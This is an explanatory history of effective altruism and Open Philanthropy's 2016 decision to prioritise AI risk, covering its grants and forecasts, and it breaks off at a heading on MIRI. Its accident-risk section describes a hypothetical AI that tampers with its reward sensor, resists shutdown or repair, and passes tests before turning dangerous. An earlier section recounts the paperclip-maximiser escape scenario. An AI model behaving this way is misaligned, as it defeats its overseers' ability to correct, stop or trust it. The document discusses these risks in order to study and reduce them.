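# Effective altruism in 2016: Open Philanthropy prioritizes AI risk

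## Effective altruism and AI risk before May 2016

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. It grew from about 2009, largely among philosophers and students in Oxford and charity researchers in the United States. By 2016 most of its work fell under three causes: global poverty, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Global poverty drew the most money and followers, and members gave to charities that hand out malaria nets, deworming tablets or cash. Animal welfare work focused mainly on animals on factory farms. Global catastrophic risks are those that could damage civilisation worldwide, and effective altruists counted nuclear war, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence among them.

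In May 2016 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder close to the movement, published its case for making AI risk a major priority that year. Few effective altruists would have ranked AI first. *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by .impact, drew answers from 2,352 people who called themselves effective altruists, and 37% of those sampled named poverty as the top priority. Research into how to choose between causes came second with 9.4%, so AI got at most that share. Nobody keeps a register of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample. The survey team started with the movement's Facebook group and warned that respondents were probably not typical.

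### The organisations and their money

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, met in a college graveyard in the spring of 2009 and talked for five hours. Ord and MacAskill (2016) told the story at the movement's main conference, in *Opening Keynote at the EAG San Francisco 2016*. Within months they launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise 10% of their income to the most effective charities. It had 23 members at the start and almost 2,000 by 2016, with nearly $800 million pledged, most of it not yet paid. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The founders placed both projects under one umbrella charity. After long discussion they called it the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and the movement later took its name from the charity.

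GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, began in 2007 and published its first recommendations a year later. It also looked at programmes in the United States, such as education for disadvantaged children in New York City, but dropped them because donors could do much more for people in poor countries. By 2016 GiveWell was directing over $100 million a year to its top charities. Its largest partner was Good Ventures, the charitable foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Ord dates the partnership to 2011, though Good Ventures announced it in June 2012.

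That partnership led to GiveWell Labs, a project to look for good giving opportunities beyond proven poverty charities. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced the project's new name on 20 August 2014 in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (Karnofsky, 2014). At first Open Philanthropy was only a brand, and its staff worked for either GiveWell or Good Ventures (Open Philanthropy, 2014). In spring 2016 it was still part of GiveWell and hoped to separate by the end of the year. It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

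Two much smaller organizations worked on AI risk itself. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord had worked, studied humanity's long-run prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, did mathematical research meant to ensure that machines smarter than humans would have a good effect on the world. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was one of its major donors.

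### The founders' own history of the movement

In his half of the 2016 keynote, Ord traced the ideas behind effective altruism to the scientific revolution, the Enlightenment and the utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer. He insisted that effective altruism is broader than utilitarianism and leaves room for rights and equality. He also described how researchers had brought experiments and cost-effectiveness analysis into medicine and then into foreign aid. By his account, GiveWell and Giving What We Can appeared almost as soon as the evidence made them possible.

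He treated the rationalist community as a separate strand. Its members were trying to reason more accurately, and they gathered online around the blogs Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009). They regularly discussed existential risks, which are risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for Overcoming Bias from the start, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were among the first to argue that advanced AI posed such a risk. Ord said that he had told the rationalists about GiveWell. LessWrong in turn introduced many people to effective altruism. Of the effective altruists whom .impact sampled, 20% had first heard of the movement there, more than through any other route.

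MacAskill recalled that when Ord first spoke to him about existential risk, he thought Ord was "literally insane". Seven years later, he named global catastrophic risks, poverty and factory farming as the movement's priority causes. In the same talk he described effective altruism as a method, "not even a list of preferred causes", and asked the audience to look for a "Cause X" that nobody had yet thought of. Naming priorities is compatible with calling effective altruism a method, but a newcomer who repeatedly heard the same three causes might reasonably have taken them for a list.

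AI had no special place in this account. Ord took thermonuclear war as his model of a man-made existential risk and presented worry about later technologies as a natural generalisation from it. MacAskill's examples of work with huge potential were gene editing to fight malaria, meat substitutes and better forecasting of world events.

### A word from 2017

Later writers describe a "longtermist turn" in effective altruism in these years, but according to The Conversation's *Longtermism*, MacAskill coined the name "longtermism" in 2017. He proposed it that October as the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter more than anything else about them. He later settled on a milder definition, that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In 2016, people with such views usually said they were interested in "x-risk reduction", where "x-risk" is short for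 existential risk.

The old and new labels differ in meaning. Someone who expects AI to endanger everyone alive within a few decades has enough reason to work on it, whatever they think about the far future. People who do care about the far future may prefer to reform political institutions or speed up economic growth. A grant for AI safety in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the funder was a longtermist.

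### Choosing causes, and backing projects that will probably fail

Open Philanthropy picked its first focus areas in 2015 and 2016 by three criteria:

- Importance: how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Lower odds of a global catastrophe count as a benefit here, alongside better health and higher incomes.
- Neglectedness: how little attention others give the problem, other major philanthropists in particular. In Open Philanthropy's *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 2* the word is "uncrowdedness".
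- Tractability: whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress.

Staff looked for causes that were strong on some combination of these. They set no fixed weights, so a great deal hung on judgement.

On 4 April 2016 Open Philanthropy published a post by Karnofsky on another principle, hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail because a few large successes can make up for the failures. Karnofsky was open to projects with a more than 90% chance of failure. He compared two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He called them equally promising. The expected value of a grant is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, and both grants have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000 = 500 for the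 second).

If the gamble would instead prevent 6,000 deaths when it succeeds, it would prevent 600 in expectation. A funder who goes by expected value should then choose it over preventing 500 deaths for certain, although it has a 90% chance of failing. With ten independent grants of this kind, there is still about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all of them fail.

The result depends on the 10% estimate. If the true chance is 2%, the same gamble would prevent 120 deaths on average, less than a quarter as many as the safe grant, and the funder could not tell from a single failure which figure was right. In the current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* page, staff say they suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and they accept this as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

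Karnofsky's evidence that such bets are worth making came mostly from history. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors changed the American legal profession by funding long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict. These famous successes are weak evidence of the odds unless one also knows how many similar projects failed. Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote and replied that he had not drawn his cases from a huge pool.

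Karnofsky's stronger argument for taking risks was that good evidence usually takes a sustained and well-funded effort to produce, so a donor who insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored rather than neglected ones. GiveWell relied on such evidence in its poverty work. Open Philanthropy would not require it, a high probability of success, or the agreement of experts, though he thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed.

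That leaves a funder open to influence from its own social circle. Karnofsky wrote that he lived in the same house as friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and that a rule against taking their advice would deprive him of some of the opinions he valued most. He promised that staff would tell decision-makers about their connections, seek out the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. He also accepted that some grants would have strong support from friends and little from anyone else. AI risk fitted that description well. Luke Muehlhauser, a research analyst at GiveWell, had previously run MIRI.

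### The August 2015 overview

GiveWell's staff had been talking with MIRI since 2011, partly because GiveWell's audience was interested in the institute. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the meetings and a 2012 post in which Karnofsky explained his doubts about MIRI. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy named AI a priority within its programme on global catastrophic risks.

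Five months later, GiveWell published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a "shallow" overview, which meant that staff worked for a fixed time and did not try to answer every question. The overview described two kinds of danger. People might use powerful AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or war, or an AI system might escape control while pursuing a goal that its makers had specified badly. Bostrom's example of the second, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a factory AI that converts the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Such a machine may understand what people want and still pursue the goal they gave it instead.

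The known budgets for work on AI risk were small, which suggested that the field was neglected. GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, based on MIRI's 2014 revenue of $1,237,557 and the institute's 2013 budget. Three other organisations on GiveWell's list were too new to have figures.

The case for importance was more tentative. Staff did not know when machines might match people at most jobs, how fast they would then improve, or whether narrower tools would change the world first. It was also uncertain whether advanced AI would be an agent choosing actions to reach a goal, which the argument about losing control seems to require. Staff still favoured preparing, because they concluded that the risk was plausible and the stakes extremely large.

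GiveWell also relied on a January 2015 open letter in which many leading AI researchers called for work on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". It was unclear whether the signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of AI. GiveWell reasoned that if they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and if they had signed without thinking about it, their inattention was also a reason to err on the side of concern. The second half of that argument shows only that the experts had neglected the problem, not what they would have concluded if they had studied it.

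Tractability was the weakest of the three. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and people working closer to the time might make early efforts redundant. But staff hoped that building a research field early would help later. They and their two main advisers found it "intuitively plausible" that success on some of the proposed research would reduce the risk. The advisers were Dario Amodei, then at Baidu's AI laboratory in Silicon Valley, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford.

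### The first grant

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run organisation in Boston, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk then promised it $10 million for research, and the institute invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million in grants. It received some 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million.

Amodei and Howie Lempel, the programme officer for catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications and concluded that with $6 million, the institute would have to turn away good projects. Open Philanthropy sent representatives to the review panel in June and decided to contribute $1,186,000, roughly a sixth of the round. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* (2015) dates the contribution to August. The institute chose 37 teams, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts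 Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). Three projects dealt with AI systems that learn what people prefer by watching their behaviour. Others covered autonomous weapons, the economic effects of AI and, at MIRI, the control of superintelligent systems.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to fund extra projects and partly because its staff feared that rejecting good applicants would put them off AI safety. Staff saw the round as the first to explicitly invite mainstream academics into the subject. They acknowledged that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, and that there were fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led them to expect. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the institute had told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance. Deep learning, the technique behind the next decade's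 leading AI systems, was under-represented among the winners. Staff did not expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding.

The round also led Open Philanthropy to its programme officer for AI risk, Daniel Dewey. Open Philanthropy later recorded that he had helped the institute run the round. On 29 April 2016 Open Philanthropy (2016) announced that he would work on AI risk full-time and that Karnofsky and a colleague, Nick Beckstead, would also give it significant time. It planned to make at least $10 million in grants in each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but set no such target for AI. It committed senior staff time to AI instead, and Karnofsky expected their other work, including the search for new causes, to suffer.

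## Open Philanthropy's argument for making AI risk a priority

On 6 May 2016, a week after announcing Dewey's new role, Open Philanthropy published two posts by Karnofsky that made the case for working on AI risk. In the first, he explained how much he thought AI might change the world, and how soon. In the second, he argued that a philanthropist could do something useful about the dangers. Karnofsky wrote that without the forecast in the first post, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority.

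### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. Under the second definition, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three tests:

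- Science: AI systems can do everything that human scientists would have to do, without human help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- Jobs: AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

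Karnofsky thought that AI meeting any of these tests would quite likely fit the first definition too. He did not require it to be conscious or to match people at everything. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world while being useless at most other jobs. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" are narrower terms, because both imply ability across nearly all intellectual work. Karnofsky's broader definition allows more ways for his forecast to come true.

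### At least 10% within 20 years

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He also wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the odds and that trying might be futile.

He looked first at surveys of experts, and found the TOP100 survey, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, the most useful. It asked researchers when they expected machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". For a 10% chance of such machines, the median answer was 2024 and the mean 2034, both within Karnofsky's 20 years. But he suspected that most respondents had answered quickly, without breaking the question into parts. People who agree to answer such questions may be unusually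 enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. They may also have overlooked how fast the field's funding and number of researchers were growing, which would make their dates too late. He gave the survey little weight, and gave only slightly more to estimates of when computers would match the processing power of a human brain, since processing power alone is a poor guide to what AI can do.

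Recent results in deep learning influenced him more. Deep learning is a general method for fitting very complex models to data, and by 2016 researchers were applying it to one field after another. In a well-known image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Errors in transcribing a standard set of phone calls fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

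These results were relevant to whether a few general methods underlie most intellectual skills, a question Karnofsky thought neither AI research nor neuroscience had settled. If every skill needs its own algorithm, transformative AI will require a great many separate discoveries, but if a few methods cover most skills, it could come much sooner. He saw a "live possibility" that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning would be enough.

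To judge how likely that was, he relied on three technical advisers: Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another machine learning researcher. They spent several months listing the "core open problems" in AI, the kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. Three more early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. Karnofsky did not think the list looked especially long, and many of the problems seemed likely to share solutions. None clearly required decades of trial and error, as growing meat from stem cells might. Taken together, the researchers' estimates put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or greater.

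That was the most direct support for the forecast, but also the hardest to assess, because the six researchers had not published their list. The group could also have missed obstacles that nobody had reached yet, and Karnofsky acknowledged that there might be many core problems the participants had not thought of.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the second post, Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, applied Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing causes. On importance, he expected AI to do more good than harm, through better medicine, safer cars and faster science. But he worried about the two dangers in the 2015 overview, which he now called misuse risk (people using powerful AI for bad ends) and accident risk (a capable system pursuing a goal its designers did not intend).

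He illustrated accident risk with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. DeepMind had built one that treated the score in Atari games as its reward and learned to play many of them very well. A far more capable system, acting outside a video game, might instead alter the sensor that reports its reward so that the reading is always at the maximum, and then avoid being shut down or repaired for as long as possible. This would formally solve the problem its designers had set. The system might not discover this solution until it had enough skill and real-world data, so it could pass every test and still become dangerous in use. Companies racing to release their systems might also skimp on precautions.

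Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. He had heard widely differing opinions on the size of the risk. He considered job losses from automation a lower priority because they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

He also argued that the risks were neglected. A few organisations, most of them with ties to effective altruism, worked on reducing the risks, but hardly anyone in them had much experience of mainstream AI research. Mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to study the risks. Few institutions with policy expertise were working out how governments should respond to transformative AI. Musk was now putting his effort into OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

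Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and he had believed that its designers would use methods so different from those of 2016 that early safety research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because of the 20-year forecast, since transformative AI that came that soon was more likely to resemble existing systems. He had also heard of technical problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three co-authors, described several of these problems, and Karnofsky updated his post to link to it.

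Even so, he claimed only "reasonable" tractability, which he thought was enough given the other two criteria. Much of his hope rested on the people grants would bring into the field, who might be useful later even if their first projects were not. In a later podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that almost anyone's skills could now be useful in AI safety, whereas the field had once needed theorists who could set their own direction. This supports his bet on building a field, but it does not show that the early research reduced any risk.

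### Why a 10% chance could be enough

Karnofsky argued that the stakes were high enough to "more than compensate" for there being only a 10% chance that they would matter within 20 years. All else being equal, a cause with a 10% chance of mattering has a higher expected value than one that is certain to matter if its stakes are more than ten times as high. At his more cautious figure of 1%, they must be more than a hundred times as high. The most ambitious U.S. policy changes that Open Philanthropy had considered would have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, whereas Karnofsky thought the damage from misuse of transformative AI could be nearly limitless.

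The expected benefit also depends on two probabilities that Karnofsky did not quantify: the chance that transformative AI leads to catastrophe, and the chance that a funder's grants prevent it. Suppose the first is 5% and the second is one in a thousand. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive in 2016, about 7.4 billion people, the grants would save 37,000 lives in expectation (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 7.4 billion). If the chance of preventing it is instead one in 100,000, the figure drops to 370. A funder could therefore accept Karnofsky's forecast but reject his conclusion because they think grants are too unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

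The sum counts only people who were already alive, so the argument for working on AI in 2016 did not depend on concern for distant generations. Someone who did care about them would have considered the stakes even higher.

### Objections and replies

Some prominent researchers thought it was too early to work on AI risk. Andrew Ng, one of the best known, compared working to stop AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars. He said the problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work on it productively. Karnofsky accepted that this might be true of some forms of AI, but he had found no systematic argument for Ng's view and preferred surveys to brief public remarks. Since he also thought the surveys recorded off-the-cuff opinions, his reply shows little more than that experts disagreed.

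Karnofsky also addressed the history of false alarms, which Luke Muehlhauser had studied for Open Philanthropy. He concluded from Muehlhauser's work that researchers had been much too optimistic in at least one period before the mid-1970s, and he admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them. He argued that researchers had mostly been careful since then, so the record was a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat but not to dismiss them. He answered the complaint that such an extreme prediction needs extraordinary proof by arguing that two comparable transitions had already happened in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300.

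A more philosophical objection is known as Pascal's mugging. If the stakes are high enough, even a tiny probability can give an action enormous expected value, so anyone with a sufficiently alarming story could demand all of a donor's money. Karnofsky had rejected such reasoning for years. He denied that he was now using it, because his 10% estimate came from an investigation that could have produced a lower figure. A longer and more varied list of core open problems, for example, would have lowered it. He also did not assign 10% to every speculative idea. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at no more than 5%.

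The reply is right about the forecast, since 10% is not minuscule. It is a weaker defense of the decision to fund the work, because in the calculation above the grants have only a five-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, even assuming a 10% chance of transformative AI.

Karnofsky saw a risk of an echo chamber in his own circle. His three advisers were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and none was yet a senior researcher. To test the advisers' views, he and his GiveWell colleagues asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside that circle, making a particular effort to find sceptics. By the time of the post, they had held 25 of these conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly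 supportive.

However, a few high-profile researchers who Karnofsky suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had spent little time on the question, so their support was closer to a lack of objections than an informed endorsement.

Outsiders could check part of this case by reading the surveys, the history of failed predictions and the results in deep learning. But Karnofsky did not think that the surveys and trends alone justified his view, and what persuaded him most was a set of confidential conversations. He wrote that readers given the list of core problems would still struggle to judge it unless they were experts or had advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his, and he did not expect the post to convince them. He deserves credit for being open about this, but Open Philanthropy was giving AI a large share of its senior staff's time because Karnofsky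 trusted a few friends.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky had once been skeptical of AI risk himself. He first heard about it in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who later joined the effective altruism movement. The idea fascinated him, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that experts had good arguments against it that they had not bothered to make.

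In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. MIRI hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, compatible with what people want. Karnofsky objected that switching on such a machine would be a huge bet on an untested theory. He thought disaster was more than 90% likely even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He also thought MIRI had overlooked a safer option, which he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route and lets the user decide whether to follow it, whereas an "agent" would carry out the best action itself. He put the chance that MIRI's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless at more than 90%.

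He also complained that MIRI had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. But he already called reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

In September 2016 Karnofsky published a long essay for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describing how his views had changed. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that their colleagues mostly ignored the risks without having concrete reasons to dismiss them. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, but it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI with human values was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents.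 He had also learned that reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build than tools, and that the workings of deep learning systems were very hard to inspect. Reports from the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico finally convinced him that the experts had no strong hidden arguments for dismissing the risks.

He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. In a shorter post, *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from being sceptical of funding AI risk work and effective altruist organisations to advocating it.

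Two of the lessons he drew were to be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an idea, and quicker to take up ideas that were popular among effective altruists. If the movement were wrong about AI, both habits could make his mistake harder to correct. He still insisted on investigating an argument thoroughly before acting on it, and he did not adopt every view in the movement. For example, he continued to reject the claim that it is irrational for anyone who cares about future generations to give to GiveWell's top charities.

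### The forecast in late 2026

A little over half of Karnofsky's 20 years have passed. AI has come closest to meeting the science test. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a result in theoretical computer science that researchers had sought since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. AI agents have also worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the agents had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

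This does not yet meet the test, though it would have astonished a reader in 2016. A theorem is not a technology that transforms civilisation, and the agents at Anthropic worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. The test also depends on what people "ultimately" credit with a transition, so they may not recognise that AI has met it until years afterwards.

The jobs test looks further from being met. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models produced most of the code at the leading AI developers, though four years earlier they could barely write a sensible line. The measured effect on the whole economy is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Employers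 can take years to adopt a technology, so low gains do not prove that AI lacks the ability. But much of the world's work in 2016 was physical, in fields, in kitchens and on building sites, and AI cannot yet do most of it unaided at a similar cost.

As for the third test, no surveillance system, autonomous weapon or other AI-centred technology has yet driven a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

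Transformative AI had therefore not arrived by December 2026, but the progress since 2016 favours Karnofsky's forecast over the view that it was centuries away. Whether it arrives by 2036 will be only limited evidence about his estimate, because "at least 10%" is compatible with either outcome. If it does arrive by then, that will favour a 10% forecast over a 1% forecast by a factor of ten.

### Regulation and the advisers' later careers

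In 2016 Karnofsky thought government regulation of AI "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive". Regulation might slow systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that paying people to discuss misuse would encourage them to stir up alarm and cause premature regulation. He was willing to consider funding independent analysis of when regulation would make sense, even if the analysts argued against it.

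Ten years later, his former adviser, Dario Amodei, was asking for legislation. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and in November he proposed principles for a law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the field as a whole. The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

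The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Karnofsky opposed regulating the AI of 2016, which he considered mostly harmless, while Amodei wants rules for much more powerful systems. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

Amodei is now chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that he and Olah co-founded with several others. Steinhardt became a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 under a partnership that began with a $30 million grant, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, according to Coefficient Giving. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Fortune (2025) reported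 the appointment and that she is Dario Amodei's sister. Karnofsky's work at Anthropic includes the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments for reducing the risks of its models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

These jobs show how small the circle was, and that some of the people who warned Open Philanthropy about advanced AI went on to build it. They are not evidence that money influenced the forecast, because Anthropic did not exist in 2016. Outsiders also have less information about such ties than they once did. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that decision-makers still consider personal relationships before approving a grant, but that since August 2017 the organisation has generally not published them, and that it removed most of its earlier disclosures from its website.

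## How much money and how many careers moved to AI safety

Open Philanthropy recommended about $11 million in grants for AI risk in 2016, roughly nine times what it had put into the Future of Life Institute's research round the year before. Its recommendations across all causes also grew, from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, so AI's share less than doubled, from about 6% to about 11%.

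### The 2016 grants by cause

Open Philanthropy published the totals in its review of the year, along with any results it could already point to. AI received the least of the four causes that had full-time staff:

| Cause | Recommended in 2016 | Early results |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and pandemics | about $21 million | None yet |
| Criminal justice reform | about $20 million | An Illinois law that a grantee expected to reduce the prison population by about 3,000 |
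| Farm animal welfare | about $15 million | Cage-free pledges that would benefit over 250 million hens a year if companies kept them |
| AI risk | about $11 million | None yet |

Open Philanthropy also recommended that Good Ventures give $50 million to GiveWell's top charities, but did not count that in the $100 million. Including it lowers AI's share to about 7%. The GiveWell charities were due to get more than four times as much as AI.

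AI and biosecurity together came to $32 million, almost a third of the main total. The shift toward global catastrophic risks was therefore clearer than the shift toward AI in particular, though half of the $32 million was for one biosecurity organisation, the Center for Health Security.

These figures count grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended, whether or not it had paid them yet. A grant counted once a member of staff had proposed it and Tuna and Karnofsky had approved it. Staff usually still had to finish their checks and agree terms with the recipient, and in many cases a donor-advised fund (a charity that holds donors' money and takes their advice on where to send it) then had the final say. Two of the four main AI grants were not awarded until 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) lists an award date of March, and its *Montreal Institute for Learning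 Algorithms* (2017) lists July. These two grants account for about $4.4 million, or 40% of the AI total, so adding up grants by award date gives a much lower figure for 2016.

### The bet of staff time

The grant totals are a poor test of what Open Philanthropy had promised in May. Karnofsky, its executive director, had written that the larger "bet" on AI would be senior staff time, which was scarcer than money, and not necessarily funding. He was not sure his team would find any very large grants to make that year.

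Dewey, Karnofsky and Beckstead worked on AI as planned, and their colleague Helen Toner gave it part of her time. Open Philanthropy did not publish their hours, so outsiders cannot compare them with the time senior staff gave to other causes. Open Philanthropy reported in its review that the AI work had not required it to cut or suspend any other top priority. That was a better outcome than Karnofsky had predicted, but this account may be a little generous. Open Philanthropy had set no target for scientific research in 2016, partly because senior staff would be busy with AI, and at the end of the year it still had not chosen its focus areas in science. The delay was also partly due to its wait for scientific advisers, who only started in the middle of the year.

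Dewey (2017) told effective altruists in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, that AI was still taking up a lot of senior staff time at Open Philanthropy. He had thought many other funders might enter the field after all the publicity, but few had.

### Berkeley, Montreal and Oxford

Almost all of the $11 million went to four recipients. The largest grant, $5,555,550 over five years, was to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center and had collaborators at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. They planned to study how a machine could learn people's values from their behaviour, and how it should handle goals containing words like "health" that nobody can define completely.

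Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and draw in researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. It knew of no mainstream academic of Russell's seniority who was more focused on AI's risks. Russell already had some funding, including $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but would probably not have announced a centre without a large new grant.

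Staff also recorded a forecast so that they could later check their judgement. They gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good. To spend that much, the centre would have to raise money elsewhere, since the grant was worth only $1.1 million a year. The forecast didn't cover whether the research made AI safer, which staff could hardly have measured in two years.

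The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms was due to receive $2.4 million over four years. Two-thirds was for Yoshua Bengio, who led one of the world's best deep learning groups, and the rest was for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave Bengio $400,000 a year, which was all he thought he could use on safety, and left him free to change his projects. Some of its advisers doubted his research plan. But many of the most talented people in machine learning worked in his laboratory before taking jobs elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy made the grant partly in the hope of interesting them in safety.

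Open Philanthropy granted the Future of Humanity Institute $1,995,425. It expected the institute to add £1 million of this to its reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and to spend the rest on junior staff. Beckstead, who investigated the grant, admired Bostrom's work and called *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk to date. But he thought additional funding might achieve less than earlier funding, because much of the institute's most influential work came from Bostrom, who already had funding and gave junior researchers little guidance. According to its *Annual Review 2016*, the institute grew by a third that year, to about 24 people, and its researchers met weekly with DeepMind's to discuss safety.

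Open Philanthropy classified the whole Oxford grant as AI funding, although it also paid for hiring a biosecurity specialist. The Berkeley and Montreal grants, about $8 million in total, came to only $1.7 million a year, but that was still a lot for such a small field. In *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (April 2016), the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that all funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines was well under $10 million a year.

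### The dispute over MIRI

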